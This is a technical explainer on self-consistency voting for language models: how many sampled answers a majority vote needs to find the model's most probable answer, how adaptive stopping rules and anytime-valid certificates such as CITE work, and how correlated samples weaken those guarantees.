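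With 76 samples, the Chernoff bound guarantees at most a 26% chance of missing the most probable answer, while the normal approximation gives 5%. Both fall at nearly the same exponential rate when the gap is small, but the Chernoff bound omits a factor well below 1. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan compared the formulas with a million simulations of a question whose three answers had probabilities of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27. A corrected normal approximation came very close to the exact result as the number of samples grew, while the Hoeffding, Bernstein and Chernoff bounds were noticeably too high.

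### Nearly tied answers

Under the normal approximation, limiting the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 2.7 × σ²/δ² samples, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed. Reducing the gap from 0.15 to 0.02 multiplies it by about 70. With the runner-up at 0.38, a vote of 100 samples returns 15 instead of 12 about 41% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 does so about 24% of the time.

Lowering the chance of a miss takes relatively few extra samples. In the original word problem, cutting it from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50, takes 267 samples instead of 76, or about 3.5 times as many.

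The number of samples needed also depends on the size of the top two probabilities. If the mode has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up 0.40, the gap is 0.15, as in the word problem, but the vote needs about 112 samples. If the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05, with the rest spread over very rare answers, the gap is the same but about 28 samples are enough, because most samples go to neither of the top two and so add no noise to the lead.

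Feng and colleagues therefore measure a question's difficulty by its margin, which they define as

m = (√p_c − √p_r)²

where p_r is the probability of the runner-up. The margin is 0.012 for the pair 0.55 and 0.40, and 0.050 for 0.20 and 0.05. They prove that the chance of a miss falls approximately as fast as exp(−*mn*), or faster.

They checked this with Llama and Qwen models on three benchmarks by fitting an exponential curve to the chance of a miss on each question. In the four combinations they highlight, the fitted rates were about 1.22 to 1.54 times the margin, and the two had correlations of 0.86 to 1.00. Rates above the margin are expected because the exponential formula leaves out a factor that also shrinks as *n* grows. The experiments treated 100 stored answers per question as the true distribution and drew the votes from it, so they test the formula but not whether runs of a real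 model are independent.

The gap between the probabilities of the top two answers is unknown before sampling, so choosing a fixed number of samples means choosing the smallest gap at which the vote reliably picks the more probable answer. If the top two answers have a combined probability of 0.65, the 40 samples that Wang and colleagues used in 2022 are enough for a gap of about 0.20 or more. Other methods, such as the one in *CITE* (2026), use the answers seen so far to decide when to stop sampling.

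Lowering the temperature often widens the gap, but it can also change the mode, as it did in the two-step example. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*. They say that the vote needs far too many samples to become stable at high temperatures, but that low temperatures may amplify the model's biases.

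### Ties, inflated shares and unseen answers

Ties are common in small votes. Two sampled answers to the word problem differ 75% of the time. If the program then picks one at random, the vote returns 12 with probability 0.16 + 0.48/2 = 0.40, the same as a single run. This holds for any answer distribution, so a vote over two samples is never better than a single run. With five samples, 12 ties for first place about 22% of the time.

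Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's formula counts ties as misses, while Feng and colleagues break them at random, so their error rates for votes with few samples are not directly comparable. Returning whichever tied answer appeared first has the same effect as a random choice, because independent samples are equally likely to arrive in any order. Choosing the alphabetically first answer always favors the same answers, so it is not equivalent to a random choice.

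The winner's share of the votes also tends to overstate its probability. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.5 and the model answers five times. The votes split 5–0 with probability 2/32, 4–1 with probability 10/32 and 3–2 with probability 20/32. The average number of votes for the leader is

(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / 32 = 3.44

The leading answer therefore gets 69% of the votes on average, 37.5 percentage points more than an equally probable answer. With 100 samples, it still gets 54% on average.

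If an answer is chosen before sampling, its share of the samples is an unbiased estimate of its probability. The share of the most common answer in the samples overestimates that answer's probability on average, because the same samples are used to pick the answer and to estimate its probability. One remedy is to use some of the samples to find the most common answer and the rest to estimate its probability. Without this split, a rule such as "trust the answer if at least 75% of the samples agree" can accept more answers when it uses fewer samples, even if the model's probabilities are the same.

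A third difficulty is that a likely answer may not have appeared yet. An answer with probability 0.05 is absent from 50 samples with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Even the answer 12, which has probability 0.40, is absent from five samples about 8% of the time. After 50 samples of the word problem, about twelve of the twenty stray answers will not have appeared, with a combined probability of about 0.12.

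Unseen answers matter to the vote only if one of them could be the mode. If 20 of 50 samples agree on one answer, an unseen answer is very unlikely to be more probable. But if all 50 samples differ, as they might for an essay or a program compared word for word, the vote provides almost no information about the mode. In that case, counting equivalent answers as the same helps more than drawing a few extra samples.

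### More samples cannot correct a wrong mode

All these errors shrink as the number of samples grows, but only because the vote becomes more likely to return the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 15 in the version where 12 has a probability of 0.40 and 15 has 0.38. A single run is right 38% of the time, and a vote of 100 is right about 41% of the time. With 5,300 samples, the vote is right only about 5% of the time because it reliably returns the mode, 12.

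Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the two kinds of error in a formula. They treat an answer's share of the votes as a prediction of whether the answer is correct. If the model gives the answer with probability *p*, the expected squared error of that prediction is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − t)²

where *t* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. They call the first term the estimation error and the second the model error. For 12 in the original word problem, where it is correct, these are 0.24/*n* and 0.36. Going from 10 samples to 100 reduces the estimation error from 0.024 to 0.0024, and the model error stays at 0.36.

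Model error in this sense can be large even when the mode is correct, since 12 still wins a vote over many samples. The formula uses the probability of one answer at a time and doesn't compare it with the probabilities of the other answers.

### From one question to a whole benchmark

On a single question, the chance of missing the mode falls exponentially. Over a whole benchmark, it can fall much more slowly because some questions are nearly tied. Feng and colleagues derive this by averaging the exponential formula over all the questions:

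E(n) = ∫ exp(−mn) f(m) dm

Here E(*n*) is the average chance of a miss with *n* samples per question, and *f*(*m*) describes how common each margin *m* is. For large *n*, the exponential is close to zero unless *m* is very small, so E(*n*) depends almost entirely on the questions with the smallest margins.

When the gap δ is small, the margin is approximately δ²/(4p̄), where p̄ is the average of the top two probabilities. Suppose that very small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones. Then the share of questions with a gap below some small value is proportional to that value. Because the margin grows with the square of the gap, the share of questions with a margin below *m* is proportional to √m. Near zero, *f*(*m*) is therefore about *a*/√m for some constant *a*. Substituting *u* = *mn* gives

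E(n) ≈ ∫ exp(−mn) × (a/√m) dm = (a/√n) × ∫ exp(−u)/√u du = a√π / √n

With *n* samples, the vote is unreliable on questions whose gap is smaller than roughly 1/√*n*, and the share of such questions shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The average chance of a miss therefore follows a power law. It is also proportional to 1/√*n*, so four times as many samples only halve it.

For yes-or-no questions, the chance that the vote misses the mode can be calculated exactly. The table gives this chance as a percentage for a single question whose mode has a probability of 0.6 and for a benchmark whose modes have probabilities spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

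| Samples per question | Single question | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| 99 | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 399 | 0.003% | 2.0% |

Feng and colleagues show that the result holds for different mixes of questions. They start with a benchmark in which every possible pair of top probabilities is equally common, then give more weight to questions whose top two answers have a high combined probability. The chance of a miss is proportional to 1/√n in both cases. If they make nearly tied questions rarer, the chance falls faster but still follows a power law. For example, it is proportional to 1/n^1.5 when they weight each question by its margin.

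A real benchmark has a finite number of questions, so one of them has the smallest gap. Unless that gap is zero, the decline must eventually become exponential again, so the power law can hold only over a limited range of sample sizes.

### Measured curves

Feng and colleagues estimated how common each margin is by sampling up to 100 questions per benchmark and smoothing the results. The distributions resembled those of their artificial benchmarks. But they estimated each margin from only 100 answers. When the top two answers each have a probability of about 0.4, such an estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so it can't distinguish a margin of 0.02 from one of 0.10. The smallest margins, which determine the power law, are therefore measured least well.

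They also measured how the vote's error rate changed with the number of samples, using Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-32B on GPQA Diamond at temperatures from 0.4 to 1. The error rate closely followed a power law on questions whose mode was correct, but the fit was weaker where the mode was wrong. This is partly because a vote that misses a wrong mode may return another wrong answer, so its accuracy depends on more than how often it finds the mode.

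With both kinds of question combined, the curves for free-response benchmarks still followed a power law up to 100 samples, approaching the error rate that remains when every vote returns the mode. The multiple-choice curves were irregular, and Feng and colleagues concluded that they could not reliably predict performance on those benchmarks.

### Dividing a fixed budget unequally

If one knew each question's margin in advance, one could use the same total number of samples more efficiently. Feng and colleagues show that a question with margin *m* should receive about

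ln(m/λ) / m

samples if *m* is above a cutoff λ, and none otherwise. The cutoff depends on the total budget. With λ = 0.001, for example, a question with a margin of 0.1 receives 46 samples and the original word problem, with a margin of 0.0175, receives 163. The nearly tied version has a margin of about 0.00026 and receives none, because its samples would reduce the total error more if they went to other questions.

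If small margins are distributed as in the derivation above, the average chance of a miss then falls in proportion to 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*, where *n* is now the average number of samples per question. At a temperature of 0.8, an approximate version of this method needed an average of 9 to 27 samples to match the error rate of a 64-sample vote, depending on the model and benchmark. However, the test relied on information that a real user doesn't have, because it used the full answer distributions to divide the samples and included only questions whose mode was correct. *PETS*, a method from 2026, uses a warm-up stage to learn about the questions before giving them different numbers of samples.

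### Adding up the probabilities of complete texts

Counting only the answers discards information when the software can read the model's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues propose an estimator called perplexity consistency, which adds up the probabilities of all the sampled texts that end in the same answer, counting each distinct text once. In the two-step example, a program that had seen all five texts would get exactly 0.33 for Y, while Y's share of the votes would keep fluctuating.

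The estimator's error comes from texts that have not appeared yet. Suppose an answer's probability *p* is divided equally among *k* texts. Each text is still missing after *n* samples with probability (1 − p/k)ⁿ, so the estimate is too low by an average of

p × (1 − p/k)ⁿ

The average shortfall shrinks exponentially with *n*, while the standard deviation of a vote share shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If *p* is 0.40 and *k* is 10, the average shortfall after 100 samples is 0.007, compared with a standard deviation of 0.049 for the vote share. But if *k* is 1,000, the shortfall is 0.384, so the method has found almost none of the answer's probability.

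A long reasoning trace is much closer to the second case, since an answer can have an enormous number of possible traces. The estimates are then much too low for every answer, and their ranking can also be wrong. If no text appears twice, perplexity consistency is the same as a vote that weights each text by its probability. As explained earlier, that vote counts the probability twice and can favor an answer with a few relatively probable texts over the mode.

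Zhou and colleagues also recognize that the advantage disappears when probabilities are very small, so their full method, RPC, removes the least probable traces before adding up the rest. It models the probabilities of the sampled traces as a mixture of a high group and a low group, then discards traces that more likely belong to the low group, unless their probability is above average.

They tested both methods on mathematics problems with InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B. The table shows the reported number of samples each method needed to match the best accuracy of a majority vote:

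| Benchmark | Majority vote | Perplexity consistency | RPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| MathOdyssey | 112 | 112 | 32 |
| OlympiadBench | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| AIME | 128 | 64 | 48 |

Perplexity consistency saved no samples on two of the four benchmarks. Its saving on AIME is also doubtful, because the paper lists its accuracy there as 9.0%, below the 9.4% for majority voting. Most of the reliable savings therefore came from removing improbable traces.

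With the full number of samples, RPC was also more accurate than the vote by an average of 1.29 percentage points. On MathOdyssey, its accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 28.3% for the vote. At 128 samples, a gain of this size probably means that RPC chose a different answer from the mode on some questions, rather than estimating the mode more precisely. The gains were smaller with DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, at 0.01 to 0.57 points on the same four benchmarks.

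### Reading the probabilities of all the answers after each trace

Another approach keeps the random traces but replaces each vote with the model's probabilities for all the possible answers. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reads these probabilities just before the model writes its final answer. For example, after one trace for a multiple-choice question, Llama-3.2-3B gave the four options probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10. An ordinary vote would record only the letter the model then wrote.

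Averaging the probabilities over many traces gives the same answer distribution as counting letters, and so the same mode, because an answer's probability is defined as a sum over traces. Unlike perplexity consistency, the method does not require sampling most of the possible traces, because each trace appears in the average as often as the model produces it.

In the earlier example with three traces, the answer 12 has a probability of 0.2 after the trace that the model produces half of the time and 0.6 after either of the other two, so its overall probability is 0.4. A single vote for or against 12 has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, while the probability read from a trace has a variance of 0.04. Averaging these probabilities therefore needs one sixth as many traces as counting votes to reach the same precision.

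Reading the probabilities removes the randomness in the final choice of answer, but not in the trace. If each trace makes one answer nearly certain, the probabilities are almost all 0 or 1 and add little information to the votes. Huang and colleagues analyze a model of the variation between traces in which reading the probabilities reduces the variance by a factor of *c* + 1, where *c* increases as the traces agree more on the probabilities.

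They also prove how much the method can reduce the number of traces needed to identify the mode reliably. When the gap is small and each trace settles on one answer, the number is proportional to 1/gap², the same as for counting. In the best case, where every trace gives the same probabilities, it is proportional to 1/gap for small gaps.

Even in the best case, one trace isn't enough, because rare traces could change the result. Suppose every trace so far has given the leading answer a probability of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.3. If one trace in eleven gave the runner-up a probability of 1, the two answers would be equally probable overall. It takes 32 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such trace.

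Huang and colleagues tested the method with 90 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux and stored traces from Qwen3-1.7B. They used the same stopping rule with the full probabilities and with single votes, and measured the average number of traces needed to identify the mode at 95% confidence. To create smaller gaps, they applied a high temperature to the final answer:

| Answer temperature | Typical gap | Full probabilities | Single votes |
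|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 25 | 42 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 28 | 91 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 42 | 347 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 77 | 1,593 |

These temperatures favor the method because they flatten the probabilities after every trace, which makes the traces agree more and single votes much noisier. At the normal answer temperature of 1, the comparison was instead how often each method identified the mode at 95% confidence within 128 traces. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 90.8% with full probabilities and 89.3% with the better of two vote-based methods. The advantage was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 80.6% against 71.7%, and for Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6% against 37.5%.

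The benefit may be small for models that reason until they reach a definite answer. In Bahuguna's experiment, the model was often nearly certain of its answer letter when it wrote it, so using the probabilities of the other letters in those samples would have left the estimate almost unchanged.

The method can also introduce errors. If the program samples final answers at one temperature but reads their probabilities at another, the average describes a different distribution from the one being sampled, and its mode may differ. The program also needs a complete list of possible answers and must add up the probabilities of equivalent forms. This is easy for multiple-choice questions with four lettered options but difficult for open questions. Many commercial services don't provide the necessary probabilities.

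Huang and colleagues' results also show that the mode is not always the correct answer. In the tests with altered temperatures, every method identified the mode at least 95% of the time on each of the 90 questions, but only 71% to 73% of the answers were correct.

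## Deciding when enough answers have been sampled

Drawing the same number of samples for every question gives easy questions more than they need and gives too few to questions whose leading answers are nearly tied. An adaptive rule stops sampling when the leading answer seems secure based on the votes so far. Some of these rules guarantee a limit on the chance of reporting an answer other than the model's mode, but none guarantees that the mode is correct.

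### Why repeated checks break an ordinary guarantee

An ordinary error guarantee assumes that the number of samples was fixed in advance. If a program instead checks the votes after every sample, each check is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for a real lead and stop before later samples can correct the error.

As Feng and colleagues describe it, Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal et al., 2023) decides when to stop sampling by comparing only the two most frequent answers, which have n₁ and n₂ votes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the model's probabilities of giving these answers, and let θ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂). The rule treats all values of θ as equally likely before sampling, so after the votes θ has a Beta(n₁ + 1, n₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when the probability that θ is below 1/2 falls under a threshold, or when the number of samples reaches a maximum.

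With a threshold of 5%, the program stops sampling when the leading answer has four votes and the runner-up has none, where the probability is (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. If the runner-up has one to four votes, it stops at 6–1, 8–2, 9–3 or 11–4.

Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.5, so neither is the mode. A program that applies this test once, after 40 samples, will declare a leader 8% of the time. If it applies the test after every sample, it will declare a leader within 40 samples 42% of the time. With no limit on the number of samples, it is certain to declare one eventually.

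The 5% threshold still gives a weaker guarantee. If θ really is spread evenly across questions with two possible answers, the program is wrong less than 5% of the time on average, however often it checks. The errors are concentrated on nearly tied questions, where the error rate can be far higher.

Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, a method from 2024, draws samples in small batches and stops when all the answers in a batch match. Feng and colleagues point out that it then returns that answer, even if a different answer has more votes overall.

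### A Bayes factor that allows for new answers

Adaptive-Consistency ignores answers outside the top two, including those that have not appeared yet. Komiyama and colleagues account for these answers with a Dirichlet process, a model of random draws in which new values can always turn up. After *n* answers, the next one is new with probability α/(α + n). They set α to 0.3, which gives 2.9% after ten answers.

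Their rule calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how much the votes have raised the odds that the leading answer is the mode:

BF = s × P / (1 − P)

Here *s* is the number of different answers so far, and *P* is the probability, given the votes, that the leader is the mode. The program estimates *P* by drawing 1,000 possible answer distributions that fit the votes and counting how often the leader is the most probable answer. It stops when the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or after a maximum number of samples (100 in the experiments).

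In their experiments, Komiyama and colleagues added one vote to each observed answer to make the rule stop sooner. By their formulas, a single answer has a Bayes factor of about 14, two identical answers about 37, and three about 89. Two votes against one give about 4. They tested thresholds as low as 2, and at the lowest thresholds the rule as described stops after one answer.

For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, adaptive sampling needed an average of three samples to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten to match the accuracy of a fixed 100. It saved a smaller share of tokens than of samples, because the rule stops early mainly on easy questions, which have short answers.

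Komiyama and colleagues prove that the rule returns the mode with probability 1 in the limit as both the threshold and the maximum number of samples go to infinity. The theorem does not bound the error rate for any particular threshold.

### Guarantees that hold at every check

The French mathematician Jean Ville published a solution to the problem of repeated checks in 1939. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 euro and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, every bet is fair or unfavorable. By Ville's inequality, the gambler then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. If the chance were higher, the gambler could quit at 20 euros and make a profit on average, which is impossible in such a game.

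A program can therefore bet on each new sample, check its fortune any number of times, and reject the hypothesis when the fortune reaches 20. The chance of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most 5% over all the checks combined. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid.

PPR-1v1, which Feng and colleagues take from a 2022 paper on finding modes, turns the Beta test into a bet of this kind. It uses the same Beta distribution but looks at the height of its curve at θ = 1/2 instead of the area below 1/2. With *K* possible answers and an error limit of ε, it stops when

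(K − 1) × (n₁ + n₂ + 1)! / (n₁! × n₂! × 2^(n₁ + n₂)) ≤ ε

For two possible answers, the gambler's fortune is 1 divided by this height. At four votes to none, the height is 5/16 and the fortune is 3.2, but Adaptive-Consistency would already have stopped. PPR-1v1 stops at eight votes to none, when the fortune is 28. On the two tied answers above, PPR-1v1 would declare a leader at most 5% of the time, however many samples it draws, while the Beta test would declare one within 40 samples 42% of the time.

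The guarantee requires knowing *K*, the number of possible answers. For open questions, Feng and colleagues base *K* on the number of different answers seen so far, which weakens the guarantee.

### Testing the leader against all other answers combined

The Martingale Majority Certificate of Cordero-Encinar and Duncan doesn't need to know the number of possible answers. Before each sample, the program notes the current leader and runner-up. It then makes two bets, each starting with a fortune of 1:

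- The first bet is that the leader is more probable than the runner-up.
- The second is that the leader is more probable than all the remaining answers combined, not counting the runner-up.

In each bet, a sample that matches the leader multiplies the fortune by 2θ, where θ is a number above 1/2 that the program sets before reading the sample. A sample on the other side of the bet multiplies the fortune by 2(1 − θ), and any other sample leaves it unchanged. The program stops when both fortunes reach 1/ε.

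If the leader is more probable than all the remaining answers combined, it is also more probable than each of them. The second bet therefore covers every rare or unseen answer at once. It excludes the runner-up because including it would require the leader to have more than half of the total probability.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate that the first bet takes about

2(p_c + p_r) / (p_c − p_r)² × ln(1/ε)

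samples, where p_c and p_r are the probabilities of the mode and the runner-up. For the word problem, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25, this is about 170 samples at ε = 0.05. In the second bet, 12 competes with answers that have a combined probability of 0.35. The same formula then gives about 1,800 samples, so the rare answers cause most of the delay.

They tested the rule on MATH-500 with a limit of 100 samples per question and ε = 0.1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used an average of 74.9 samples, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used 86.5. Accuracy was almost the same as with all 100 samples. Raising ε to 0.4 reduced the averages only to 73.1 and 81.8, which suggests that many questions reached the limit without a certificate. In those cases the program returns the leader with an estimate of the chance that it is not the mode.

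The proof of the guarantee has a gap when the leader changes. It assumes that, at every step, the current leader is no more probable than its opponent in the bet. If the true mode leads for a while and another answer then overtakes it, the program keeps the winnings from the earlier leader. The effect seems small in practice. In simulations for *CITE*, the rule issued false certificates in at most 1.4% of runs, below the 5% limit.

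### Testing one chosen answer against each rival

In CITE, a method from May 2026, the user names a target answer before sampling starts. The program then tries to show that the target is the mode by comparing it with its rivals one by one. It splits the allowed error ε equally among three parts.

The first part is a bet against the runner-up. If the target has N_r votes and a rival has N_a, the score is

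(1 + λ)^N_r × (1 − λ)^N_a

where λ is the share of the fortune that the program bets each time. The score has to reach 3/ε, which is 60 for ε = 0.05. Suppose the target is 12, λ is 0.5, and the model gives these seven answers:

| Answer | Votes for 12 | Votes for 15 | Score against 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 1.69 |
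| 12 | 4 | 1 | 2.53 |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 3.80 |

Each 12 multiplies the score by 1.5, each 15 halves it, and the 10 leaves it unchanged. After seven answers, the score is still far below 60. Passing 60 would take seven more 12s in a row, which would raise the score to 64.9. By then, 12 would lead 15 by 12 votes to one.

The program needs to check only the score against the runner-up. A rival with more votes always gives a lower score, so if this score reaches 60, the scores against all other observed rivals have reached it too. The program recalculates the score from all the votes, so when the runner-up changes, the score against the old one doesn't affect the score against the new one.

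A bet of 0.5 is too large for the word problem. With probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25, the losses outweigh the gains in the long run, and the score tends to zero. The best λ is the gap divided by the sum of the two probabilities, here 0.15/0.65 = 0.23, and the score then takes about 230 samples to reach 60. Since the probabilities are unknown in practice, CITE averages the scores for several values of λ, which takes somewhat longer. An ordinary vote returns 12 about 95% of the time after 76 samples, but a user who doesn't know the probabilities can't tell that 76 is enough.

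The second part of CITE is a lower bound *L* on the target's probability. For every value of *q*, the program makes similar bets against the hypothesis that this probability is at most *q*. *L* is the highest *q* that it can reject.

The third part is an upper bound *U* on the probability of any answer that has not appeared yet. After *t* samples, *U* is the smallest *u* for which

(1 − u)ᵗ / u ≤ ε/3

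An answer with probability *u* is missing from *t* samples with probability (1 − u)ᵗ. Dividing by *u* allows for as many as 1/*u* answers being that probable. For ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.24 after 20 samples, 0.12 after 50 and 0.036 after 200.

CITE certifies the target as soon as the score reaches 3/ε and *L* is above *U*. The first condition covers the rivals that have appeared, and the second covers those that have not. A false certificate requires at least one of the three parts to fail. Each fails with probability at most ε/3, however often the program checks, so the probability of a false certificate is at most ε.

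### How long CITE takes to stop

If the target is the mode, with probability p_r and a gap δ to the runner-up, the average number of samples is at most a constant times

[ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / δ² + [ln(1/ε) + ln(1/p_r)] / p_r

The first term is the number of samples needed to tell the target from the runner-up, and the second is the number needed to rule out an unseen answer that is more probable than the target. As with a fixed sample size, a small gap greatly increases the number of samples needed, while a stricter error limit increases it only slightly. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, so it also holds for questions with infinitely many.

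*CITE* also proves a limit on how fast any rule with the same guarantee can be. In the worst case, such a rule needs at least a constant times

ln(1/ε) × (p_r/δ² + 1/p_r)

The two results nearly match when the target's probability is not too small, but they differ more for a rare mode. If the mode has a probability of 0.05 and the runner-up 0.01, then 1/δ² is 625 but p_r/δ² is only about 31. It is an open question whether the upper bound is too high in such cases or whether a faster rule exists.

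A second version of CITE weights votes by confidence and certifies the answer with the highest average weight. The weighted gap replaces δ in the bound, so weighting can shorten sampling if it widens the gap. If the confidence scores are unrelated to the answers and average 0.5, they halve the gap and roughly quadruple the bound's first term.

### Simulations and tests on real models

The simulations used five artificial answer distributions and ε = 0.05. CITE never certified a target that was not the mode. When the target was the mode, CITE certified it within 64 samples in 89% of runs on a concentrated distribution. On a more diffuse one, it did so in 19% of runs within 64 samples, 89% within 128 and all runs within 256. When the top two answers were nearly tied or the answers were very widely spread, none of the methods tested certified many targets.

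On a distribution meant to resemble a language model's, CITE certified the target within 512 samples in 93% of runs, while the Martingale Majority Certificate certified it in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples.

The older certificate, the Martingale Majority Certificate, stalls when many rare answers are together more probable than the mode. Suppose the mode has a probability of 0.25, the runner-up has 0.10, and 65 other answers have 0.01 each, or 0.65 together. The certificate's second bet is that the leader is more probable than these rare answers combined, so it loses money on average, and it loses more as more samples are drawn. Testing a few more rivals individually doesn't help much, since most of the rare answers remain in the combined group. CITE doesn't combine the rivals, and with the best λ its score against the runner-up would reach 60 after about 120 samples.

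The tests on real models used Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B on three benchmarks: AIME 2026 (mathematics), FrontierScience-Olympiad (science), and ER-REASON (emergency medicine decisions). GPT-OSS-20B gave about 250 different answers per problem on FrontierScience-Olympiad. With up to 1,024 samples on that benchmark, CITE certified about twice as many modes as the Martingale Majority Certificate.

The two methods' certification rates were much closer on ER-REASON, where the answers are more concentrated, and never differed by more than 5.4 percentage points. For Qwen3-30B, CITE certified at least 98% of the modes after an average of about 12 samples. A fixed-sample test that corrects for the number of rivals certified only 11%, even with 256 samples or more.

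To check the error rate, the researchers made the runner-up the target. On AIME 2026 and FrontierScience-Olympiad, no method certified it more than 1.2% of the time on any problem. The highest rate overall was 5.2%, for GPT-OSS-20B on ER-REASON. With so many comparisons, a rate this close to the 5% limit could be due to chance.

### The target has to come first

CITE's guarantee applies only if the user chooses the target without looking at the samples that test it. The user can draw a few pilot samples, take their most common answer as the target, and then test it on fresh samples. If that answer is not the mode, CITE has at most a 5% chance of certifying it, and the program will usually reach its sample limit without a certificate. In the word problem, a pilot of five samples would pick 12 only 56% of the time.

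Testing whichever answer currently leads would avoid the pilot, but it amounts to testing several targets at once. If two answers are tied, the program could wrongly certify either one, so the chance of an error could be up to twice as high. *CITE* leaves open whether a version corrected for this would still be independent of the number of possible answers. The Martingale Majority Certificate follows the current leader, which makes it easier to use when the user has no candidate in mind.

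### Dividing a budget among many questions

Someone who runs a model on a whole benchmark may care more about the total number of samples than about a guarantee for each question. Blend-ASC, which Feng and colleagues propose, repeatedly gives the next sample to a question whose leading answer is still uncertain. It ranks the questions once by Adaptive-Consistency's measure of uncertainty (R₁) and once by PPR-1v1's (R₂). At step *t* of a total budget of *T* samples, it picks the question with the lowest value of

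(1 − t/T) × R₁ + (t/T) × R₂

Blend-ASC starts with Adaptive-Consistency because PPR-1v1 is too conservative when there are few samples. It then shifts to PPR-1v1 because Adaptive-Consistency can get stuck on a wrong answer that is in the lead, whereas the number of samples PPR-1v1 needs approaches the theoretical minimum as the error limit goes to zero. It also skips any question that has already received more than 16 times the average number of samples.

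The table shows how many times fewer samples each method needed than an equal division of the budget to reach the same error rate, averaged over six combinations of model and benchmark:

| Temperature and size of the equal vote | Adaptive-Consistency | Blend-ASC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 64 samples | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| 0.8, 128 samples | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.0, 64 samples | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.0, 128 samples | 2.2 | 4.0 |

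The often-quoted 6.8-fold saving applies to a temperature of 0.8. At a temperature of 1, answers vary more and the saving is about half as large. The tests also included only questions for which the mode was correct. On a full benchmark, Blend-ASC would use part of its budget to confirm wrong modes.

*PETS* estimates two numbers that describe each question in its warm-up stage, then solves an optimization problem to divide the budget among the questions. An offline version receives all the questions at once, and an online version handles them one at a time as they arrive.

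Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, show that the benefit of such a first stage depends on what share of the samples it uses. Their method draws three pilot samples per question, then draws more for questions that look close. With Qwen2.5-7B on 659 GSM8K questions, it made 42 errors with an average of 8.2 samples, while an equal vote of nine made 44. When the target was an average of five samples, the pilot used most of them, and the error rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for an equal vote of five.

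### Samples that share their reasoning

The certificates assume that the samples for a question are independent. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, November 2026) examines what happens when they are not. To save computation, a program may generate the beginning of a reasoning trace once and then sample many continuations of it. The answers are then independent given that beginning, but they all depend on that one random draw.

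In the earlier two-step example, the model starts with A or B, and its most probable answer overall is Y. If a program draws the first step only once, the most common answer among the continuations is X after A and W after B. With enough continuations, a certificate would confirm X or W, and almost never Y.

Such a certificate supports what Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe call a "realized" claim, because it concerns the reasoning that the model happened to draw for this prompt. A "population" claim concerns the model's average behavior, either over all the reasoning it could produce or over many prompts. They prove that the usual betting test remains anytime-valid for the realized claim. But its error rate for the population claim can be far above ε, and sampling more continuations of the same beginning doesn't fix this.

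If two samples from the same group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* of them are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent samples for estimating the population average. This approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows. At ρ = 0.5, for example, even a million samples from one group are worth no more than two independent ones.

The same problem arises when someone uses certificates for single prompts as evidence of a model's reliability on a whole benchmark. Across the benchmark, answers to the same prompt are correlated because some prompts are easier than others. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured this correlation with Claude Haiku 4.5, using 30 samples per prompt. Ten pilot samples selected the target answer, and each of the other 20 scored +1 if it matched the target and −1 if it did not. A positive average means that the target has more than half of the probability. This is a stricter requirement than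 being the mode, and the answer 12 in the word problem would not meet it.

| | GSM8K | AIME, 1983–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 300 | 150 |
| Correlation ρ | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Average score | +0.96 | −0.15 |
| Prompts with a positive average | 99% | 33% |

On GSM8K, the model nearly always repeated its answer, so the realized and population claims agreed. On AIME, the test certified the target for 24% of the prompts, even though the average score was negative. These certificates were correct for the individual prompts, since every certified prompt had a positive average in the 20 test samples. But they don't show that the model usually gives consistent answers on AIME.

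To test the population claim, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe average the scores for each prompt and place one bet per prompt. On AIME, this test did not certify the model in any of their resampled sets of prompts. If only the number of samples matters, the most efficient plan is one test sample per prompt, spread over as many prompts as possible. If each prompt also has a fixed cost, equal to *c* samples, the best number of test samples per prompt is about

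√[c × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

With ten pilot samples per prompt and ρ = 0.48, this is about three.

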